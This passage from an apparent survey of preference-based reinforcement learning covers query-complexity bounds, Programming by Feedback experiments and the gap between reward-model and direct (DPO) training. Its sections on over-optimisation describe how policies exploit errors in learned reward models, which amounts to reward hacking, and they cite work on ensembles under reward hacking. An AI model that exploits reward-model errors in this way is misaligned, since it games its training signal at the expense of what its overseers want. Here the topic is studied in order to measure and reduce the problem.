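Regret treats every run as costly. When runs are cheap and answers are expensive, as in a simulator, it makes more sense to count the two separately. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, do this by placing an interface between the expert and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

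The interface keeps a set of utility functions that fit the expert's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a run τ, the interface checks whether those functions all give nearly the same utility difference between τ and a fixed reference run τ₀. If they do, it returns that difference without querying the expert. Otherwise, it asks the expert to compare τ with τ₀ several times, converts the share of comparisons τ wins into a utility difference, and drops the functions that no longer fit.

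The algorithm then needs no more runs than it would with the true reward. If the expert compares single state-action pairs and each run has H steps, the bounds are proportional to

H³SA / ε² runs

H²S²A² / (α²ε²) answers,

apart from logarithms. Here ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts utility differences into probabilities. Doubling the number of states doubles the bound on runs but quadruples the bound on answers.

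Wang and colleagues also analyse comparisons of whole runs, for which the bound on the number of answers grows with the cube of the eluder dimension. This dimension is roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all the earlier runs can still mispredict a new one. For a linear utility, it is about the number of features. They modified the learning algorithm so that the bound grows linearly with this dimension, but the new bound also depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn.

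Repeated questions are a weakness of the interface, because a person who sees the same two runs many times won't give independent answers. Wang and colleagues propose an extension in which the expert ranks K runs at once, which in theory cuts the number of queries by a factor of about K when K is small. But they raise a similar doubt, because the calculation assumes that one evaluator would rank several copies of the same two runs independently, which they think is unlikely.

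They also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown. Suppose the expert prefers winning to a safe result 80 per cent of the time, and the safe result to losing 90 per cent of the time. Under the logistic curve, winning is worth 1.39 more than the safe result and losing is worth 2.20 less, so a gamble that wins two times out of three is better than the safe result. Under another curve, the same percentages might make those differences 1 and 3, and the gamble would be worse. More answers of the same kind can't show whether the expert would be better off taking the gamble.

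### Choosing which prompts to label

The choice of queries can also affect the rate. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model's whole response as a single action. Its method, APO, uses a linear utility. APO repeatedly selects the prompt and pair of responses whose utility difference is most uncertain, queries the preference between them, and refits the utility. After T answers, the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt is at most proportional to 1/√T.

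Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a shortfall that doesn't shrink in this way. In their example, every prompt depends on the same feature, and one prompt also depends on a second. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 random questions, there is at least a 98 per cent chance that the learner never sees that prompt and picks the wrong response to it, losing 11.5 units of utility.

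But averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.0001. The negative result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt, which is reasonable if a single bad response is unacceptable. In experiments with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, a batch version of APO did better than random selection. Oh and colleagues, who used a different selection rule, found no consistent benefit.

Later work extends these guarantees to other settings. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Randomized Exploration Meets Experimental Design*, return to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm explores at random, collects pairs of runs in batches and selects the most informative pairs, so several people can answer at the same time. They prove bounds on regret and on the quality of the final policy. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning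 to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives sample-complexity results for experts who choose among four answers instead of two. The extra answers make the utility harder to fit, because the likelihood can have several local optima.

| Result | What the bound limits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated policies, error-free expert | N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N | answers |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, known dynamics | regret of order d√T | comparisons, each with two runs |
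| Novoseller and colleagues | regret of S√(2AT log A) in the long run | environment steps |
| Wang and colleagues | H³SA/ε² runs and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) answers | runs and answers separately |
| Das and colleagues | worst shortfall of order 1/√T | answers |

T means different things in different rows. In the 300-step grid world, each comparison takes 600 environment steps, so a million steps would yield fewer than 1,700 answers. The formulas also leave out different constants, so we can't use them to tell which method would need fewer answers on a particular robot.

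### Programming by Feedback

*Programming by Feedback* reports query counts for several tasks. Akrour and colleagues search for policies in the solution space and score runs in the demonstration space with a linear utility, without assuming continuity between the two spaces. In each round, the software chooses a policy by the expected utility of selection and shows the user one run. The user says whether this run is better than the best one so far, which they have to remember.

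In the model of the user's mistakes, the user always picks the better of two runs if their utilities differ by more than a threshold δ. For smaller differences, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly, reaching one half for a tie. The value of δ is unknown, and the software allows it to be anything between 0 and a maximum M for each answer. A single bad mistake therefore can't rule out the correct utility function.

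The choice of M also affected the simulated users in the grid world, who made more mistakes when the software underestimated their competence. Akrour and colleagues explain that the software then learned more slowly and kept showing poor runs, which were harder to tell apart. When the software treated a competent user as competent, it soon showed better runs, and the user's error rate fell.

| Task | States | Source of the dynamics | Answers needed |
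|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 25 | model from 1,000 transitions | 30 |
| Nao humanoid robot, target at least 5 actions away | 13 | model from 1,000 transitions | 10 |
| Nao humanoid robot, target at least 10 actions away | 20 | model from 1,000 transitions | 24 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | continuous, described by 9 features | model from 33,000 transitions | 2 |
| Balancing a bicycle | continuous | simulator | 15 |

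The grid world is the 25-state, 5-action example from the beginning of this section. It took 30 answers, fewer than the 59 needed to single out one policy. This was possible because the robot didn't have to identify a unique policy, and many policies differ only in states that the robot rarely visits. The utility also scored the 25 states and ignored the actions. If the expert wanted the robot to reach one favourite state, a perfect series of five yes-or-no questions could identify that state.

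Akrour and colleagues describe needing 30 answers as relatively slow and attribute this to the representation. The model learned a separate weight for the time spent in each state and had no information about which states were adjacent. So an answer about one state gave it no information about a neighbouring state that neither run had visited.

### Does a smaller space explain the result?

Akrour and colleagues compare two of these counts with those of Wilson and colleagues, whose method infers the parameters of a target policy. On the cart-pole task, they report that their method needed about 2 answers, compared with 15 for the earlier method. On the bicycle task, theirs needed about 15, compared with 20, even though it used continuous actions and the earlier method used only five discrete ones. They attribute the improvement on the bicycle to learning in the trajectory space, which reduced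 the number of parameters by a factor of five.

The factor of five probably comes from the five actions. The earlier bicycle policy had 100 parameters, which would be 20 features for each action, whereas a utility over states needs only one weight per feature. But the factor depends on how the policy is written, and a designer could write it more compactly. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest neural-network weights, but warn that the resulting optimisation problem tends to be far from smooth.

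The cart-pole result doesn't fit the explanation well. The cart-pole utility had 9 weights and the earlier policy had 12 parameters, so the number of unknowns fell by only a quarter, while the number of answers fell by a factor of more than seven. On the bicycle, the unknowns fell by a factor of five but the answers fell by only a quarter. If having fewer parameters were the main reason for needing fewer answers, the number of answers should have fallen more on the bicycle.

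Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four cases, far too few to specify a controller, so most of the information must have come from other sources. One was the model of the dynamics, which the software estimated from 33,000 recorded transitions, as many steps as eleven full demonstrations. Another was the choice of features, nine bell-shaped regions of the pole's angle and speed. Once the software had learned that the region near upright was good, a planner could compute how to keep the pole there.

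The recorded transitions require no work from the expert, but a robot would have to collect them. *UBP2* (2026) counts earlier data and pretrained dynamics models as extra help, and argues that learning without them is a more realistic test of how efficiently a method uses feedback. Wilson's method also relied on many simulated runs, so the recorded transitions don't make the cart-pole comparison unfair to it, but neither query count includes everything the method needed to learn.

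The two studies also differ in several other ways.

- Wilson and colleagues showed two short runs from the same starting state. Akrour and colleagues showed one long run, up to 3,000 steps for the cart-pole and 30,000 for the bicycle, and compared it with the best so far.
- Wilson's simulated expert preferred behaviour close to a target policy. On the cart-pole, the simulated expert of Akrour and colleagues preferred the run that lasted longest.
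- The methods used different policies and different acquisition criteria.
- The standards of success differed. For the cart-pole, the earlier figure is the number of queries needed to keep the pole up for more than 1,400 steps, while the later study measured the share of a 3,000-step run spent in balance.

Any of these could explain the five-answer difference on the bicycle. The longer runs in particular may have helped, because a bicycle either fell within 300 steps or stayed up until the end, so a full run made success obvious. Long runs also take longer to watch, and a count of answers leaves out that time.

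Wilson's method is also unrepresentative of parameter-space models in general, because it evaluates parameter vectors by their simulated behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't test models that rely on the distance between parameter vectors, such as a Gaussian process f(θ).

Later studies don't fill this gap. Novoseller and colleagues argue that utility-based methods may need fewer samples than policy search. They describe Wilson's method as perhaps the closest to their own but didn't include it in their experiments. *PB$^2$* (2025) tests several methods, including a simple version of Dueling Posterior Sampling, with budgets of 4 to 20 answers, but none of its baselines learns preferences over policy parameters. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing queries within a single behavioural representation. Of these studies, only the 2011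 maze experiment changed the preference model's input from policy parameters to behaviour while keeping the rest of the method the same.

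## How does the choice affect the policy that is learned?

An agent can need few answers and still learn a poor policy. The chosen class may contain no good policy, the surrogate may rank the wrong policy in the class highest, or the optimiser may fail to find the policy that the surrogate ranks highest.

To separate these causes, let π* be the best possible policy and π_C the best one in the class. Let π_S be the policy in the class with the highest surrogate score, and π̂ the one that the optimiser returns. Then

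J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_C)] + [J(π_C) − J(π_S)] + [J(π_S) − J(π̂)].

The three brackets are the class error, the surrogate error and the optimisation error. If the four policies have average utilities of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the errors are 2, 3 and 1. Only the optimisation error can be negative. If the optimiser stops early at a policy with an average utility of 7, the error is −2, because this policy is better than the one a complete search would have found.

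A state-action model works with a large policy network, so the class error can be small, but the search is hard and the optimiser has many ways to exploit mistakes in the utility. A parameter-space model usually covers a handful of parameters, which makes the search easier but limits the policy's behaviour. For example, a gait with six parameters can't produce every movement a network can. Direct training stores the utility in the policy, so a limited policy class also limits which preferences the model can represent.

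### How an optimiser finds the surrogate's mistakes

If a state-action model has learned scores û(s, a) and the true scores are u(s, a), it misjudges a policy's average utility by

Σ N_θ(s, a) · [û(s, a) − u(s, a)],

where N_θ(s, a) is again the expected number of visits. Suppose û is correct everywhere except in one corner of a room, where it is 0.1 too high. In the runs that the expert compared, the robot spent about 2 of its 2,000 steps there. The mistake added 0.2 to each total, too little for a few dozen answers to reveal. A policy that drives to the corner and stays there gains almost 200.

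The mistake also tends to grow with the number of policies the optimiser considers. Suppose all the policies are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring policy is then overvalued on average by 1.5 if there are ten policies, 3.2 if there are a thousand, and 4.9 if there are a million.

Comparing clips can hide such mistakes because errors on different steps may cancel out within a clip. A policy can still benefit from the error by taking only the overvalued step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that fitting on clips but optimising on single steps badly damages credit assignment. Their method instead updates the policy using the advantages of whole segments, and they report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated manipulation and walking tasks.

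### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's surrogate score keeps rising while its true utility falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true utility, so experimenters often replace the expert with a large "gold" reward model. They train a smaller proxy on the gold model's preferences, then look for responses that score well on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

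Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For different values of N, they picked the response with the highest proxy score among N responses and checked its gold score.

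The best gold score that any N achieved grew roughly in line with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √ln M by only 40 per cent, from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √ln M, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly.

The same work gives a rule for when to stop optimising. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. In the theoretical model, the achievable gain is of order

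√min(ln M, K),

apart from a factor for how much different prompts have in common. K should therefore grow in step with ln M. A smaller K wastes some of the answers, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Picking the best of N responses corresponds to K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8 for N = 8,192.

The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A surrogate that generalises could in principle do better, so the good fit is somewhat surprising. Aouad and colleagues also selected from existing responses rather than training a policy, and none of the preferences came from humans.

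### More answers, more models or more caution

One remedy is to collect preferences about the new behaviour and refit the surrogate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a 2025 study of this approach, found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round's policy from the original model was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

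Another remedy is to train several reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes averaging their scores to limit the influence of any one model's errors. A more cautious approach, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism, lowers the score wherever the reward is uncertain.

For example, suppose three models give a familiar behaviour scores of 2.5, 3 and 2.5, and a strange one scores of 5, 5 and −1. The strange behaviour has the higher average, 3 against 2.7, but the familiar one has the higher minimum. If all three models gave the strange behaviour a 5, neither the average nor the minimum would rule it out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports this limitation in practice. Ensembles whose members differ in pretraining are more robust than those whose members differ only in later training,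 but their members still share some failures.

Researchers have found a similar rise and fall in performance with direct training, which uses no separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic ensemble for these methods that takes the lowest of several policies' implicit rewards.

In control tasks, some methods seek out uncertainty. *UBP2* queries the expert, while one is available, about segments with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. The expert can then correct the model if it overvalues a segment. After the last answer, nobody will correct such mistakes, so avoiding uncertainty is safer.

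*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) also used disagreement within an ensemble to guide exploration, with the ensemble modelling the uncertainty of the reward at each time step. On simulated drone acrobatics, the method reached 88.4 per cent of the performance of training on a hand-designed reward, compared with 55.2 per cent for a standard preference method. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from less over-optimisation, because the method also explored differently. The hand-designed rewards agreed with human judgement only 60.7 per cent of the time, so these scores are also an imperfect guide to which flights people would prefer.

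### When the optimiser fails on a usable utility

The bicycle experiment in *Programming by Feedback* shows that optimisation can fail even when the learned utility is good enough. In preliminary tests, Akrour and colleagues applied least-squares policy iteration, which picks actions by their estimated long-term utility Q(s, a), to the learned utility, but it did not produce a decent controller. They then switched to the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, which found controllers that kept the bicycle upright.

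Their explanation is that the software fits Q by minimising the average squared error, whereas policy iteration depends on the largest error. Suppose the estimates for 1,000 state-action pairs are all exact except one, which is 1 too high. The root-mean-square error is only about 0.03. But if that action is really 0.5 worse than the best one in its state, the new policy will choose it whenever it reaches that state. On a bicycle, one wrong push may cause a fall.

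CMA-ES runs each controller and scores the outcome. This takes many simulated runs, but it doesn't require estimating Q, so errors in Q can't affect its results. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the paper mentions the failure only in a footnote and gives no measurements. Policy iteration did work with learned utilities on the cart-pole and in the grid world, so state-action models don't always lead to this failure.

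### Checked where tested, uncertain beyond

With a parameter-space model, each policy the expert judges also tests f. The run reflects the real dynamics, and the expert can notice things the sensors miss. If f overvalues some θ, the search is likely to propose it, the run will disappoint the expert, and the expert's answer will lower f at θ and nearby. In Bayesian optimisation, the expert usually answers after every proposal or two, whereas a reinforcement learning agent may take thousands of steps or more between answers and can exploit errors in û at every step.

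The agent can also return the best policy the expert has seen, instead of the policy with the highest predicted utility. The expert's mistakes and lucky runs can still make a tested policy look too good, but the agent no longer depends on a prediction about an untested one.

Away from the tested points, the prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose a controller has one parameter, its gain, and the expert prefers a gain of 1 to a gain of 0. For a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1, the estimated utility is proportional to

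k(θ, 1) − k(θ, 0).

The model's prediction is highest at a gain of about 1.54, where it is 42 per cent higher than at the gain that won. Because the data show an improvement from a gain of 0 to a gain of 1, the model predicts that the improvement will continue a little beyond 1. If the robot falls over at any gain above 1.3, the policy that the model rates highest makes it fall. Running that policy once would reveal the problem, but an agent that had already used its last query would not find out.

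The result is also limited to the chosen class. A search over six gait parameters can't show that changing a seventh, such as ankle stiffness, would make walking more comfortable. Adding parameters reduces the class error but tends to increase the surrogate error, because the same number of answers has to cover a larger space. With a state-action model, the designer can enlarge the policy network without asking for new preferences, although a more flexible policy may be better at exploiting mistakes in û.

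### Reusing what the expert taught

If a designer replaces the six gait parameters with a neural network, the old f no longer has a valid input. If the software recorded the trajectories, the designer may still be able to use the answers to fit a state-action model.

A utility over behaviour should still apply after the change, although Akrour and colleagues did not test this with their 2011 surrogate. They also suggested, but did not test, that a robot might use the surrogate to adjust its policy as its motors wear out. This may be difficult because their features include motor values. A worn motor may need a stronger command to produce the same movement, so the surrogate could score the movement differently even though the expert likes it just as much. A utility based only on the resulting motion would not have this problem.

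Wirth and colleagues call a reward function a transferable and compact definition of a task, but warn that small changes to the function can lead to very different behaviour. In the transfer tests by Wilde and colleagues, success in the original situation predicted success in new ones for the driving task, but not for the mobile robot.

Updating an old utility with a few new answers can also damage it. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) adapted trained robots to a user's preferred style of movement. Recent adaptation methods overfitted when given few preferences, and the robot could no longer do its original task. To prevent this, they added a small set of parameters to the original reward model to represent the new style, and they report that this worked in simulation and on several real robot tasks.

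Reuse is harder when the new robot has different sensors or actions, because the old utility can't be applied to the new inputs. Some methods match trajectories from the two tasks and transfer the preferences from the old task to the new one. *PrefO2O* (2026) argues that this matching can be unreliable when the dynamics, the objectives or the number of state and action variables differ. It instead learns a shared representation of the differences between pairs of trajectories and uses it to generate preference labels for the new task. It gives more weight to labels with higher confidence.

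Transferring a finished policy is a different test from these experiments. Merk and colleagues flew their simulation-trained policies on a real drone without further training, which shows that the policies still worked when the dynamics changed, but not that the learned utility could be used to train a new policy for a different drone.

Experiments with language models provide more direct evidence that one utility can serve different policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to pick the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries did nearly as well as ones of the same size, and much larger ones did no better.

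### Reward models against direct training

Swamy and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why training a policy with a separate reward model usually works better than training it directly on the same preferences. In theory, the reward model should not help, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. They prove that both approaches lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including exact optimisation and a policy and reward model that can represent the same set of utilities.

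In practice, direct and two-stage training gave different results on a text summarisation task, although both used the same starting model, human preferences and DPO loss. Direct training applied the loss to the human-labelled pairs. Two-stage training first trained a reward model on those pairs, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and then applied the loss to the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when both approaches had less preference data.

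A second pass over the data did not let direct training catch up with two-stage training. The two-stage version's advantage probably didn't come from having more samples, because adding prompts until it had almost three times as much training data barely improved it. The advantage also wasn't limited to varied data, because a reward model could still improve a directly trained policy when all the preference data came from a single model.

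The reward model predicted unseen preferences better than the directly trained policy's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, seeing that people prefer runs that reach the exit without passing through walls may be enough to learn a good reward function, but learning the policy directly requires knowing which direction is best in every cell. Once a reward model has learned the simple rule, the second stage only has to search among policies that are good according to simple rules.

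If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, the two-stage version improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. The two-stage version gave no improvement when the preferences came from ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary.

The results of both tests fit the explanation, but each test also changed something else that could explain its result. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. ROUGE-L depends on a reference text that the reward model isn't given for new prompts, so the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

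### Which model is too limited?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) shows that neither approach is always better. Its main theoretical results assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which isolates the effect of what each model can represent.

| | Policy class contains the ideal policy | Policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | both find the ideal policy | two-stage training is at least as good |
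| Reward class does not | direct training is at least as good | either can win |

When only the policy class is too limited, the two-stage approach learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in that class. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the answers, which may be a different policy. When only the reward class is too limited, the reward model loses information that DPO would have kept.

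Small experiments by Shi and colleagues were consistent with this. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the policy and another model to supply the true reward for harmlessness. The two-stage approach did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers but used the true reward, and worse when they trained the whole policy but restricted the reward model.

They argue that with limited data, DPO has a harder function to learn. A reward model only has to score the finished response, while the policy's probability for each token also has to reflect how the starting model is likely to continue from there. A reward that depends on only a few features can therefore require a policy that depends on many.

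The proof is for an artificial task with two-token responses. If k of d features matter for the first token, the reward model's error after n answers is at most of order k ln d / n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's bound is about one-fourteenth of DPO's, ignoring constants.

However, the proof of the lower figure uses a hard-to-compute estimator that limits the number of features directly. The practical alternative has a guarantee of √(k ln d / n). The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d², or about a million answers here. At that point, the practical guarantee is about 0.008 and d/n is 0.001, so the theory doesn't show that the practical estimator is better than DPO. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, separate reward learning nevertheless did better than DPO as the data became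 scarcer.

This evidence applies only indirectly to models over policy parameters, because both approaches learn a utility over text, not a function f(θ) over weight vectors. The argument about simple rewards may still carry over, since f(θ) also mixes the expert's preferences with the dynamics and the way the policy uses its parameters. That mixture is probably much harder to learn than a score for behaviour if the policy is a network with thousands of weights, but f may be simpler than such a score if the policy is a controller with three gains.
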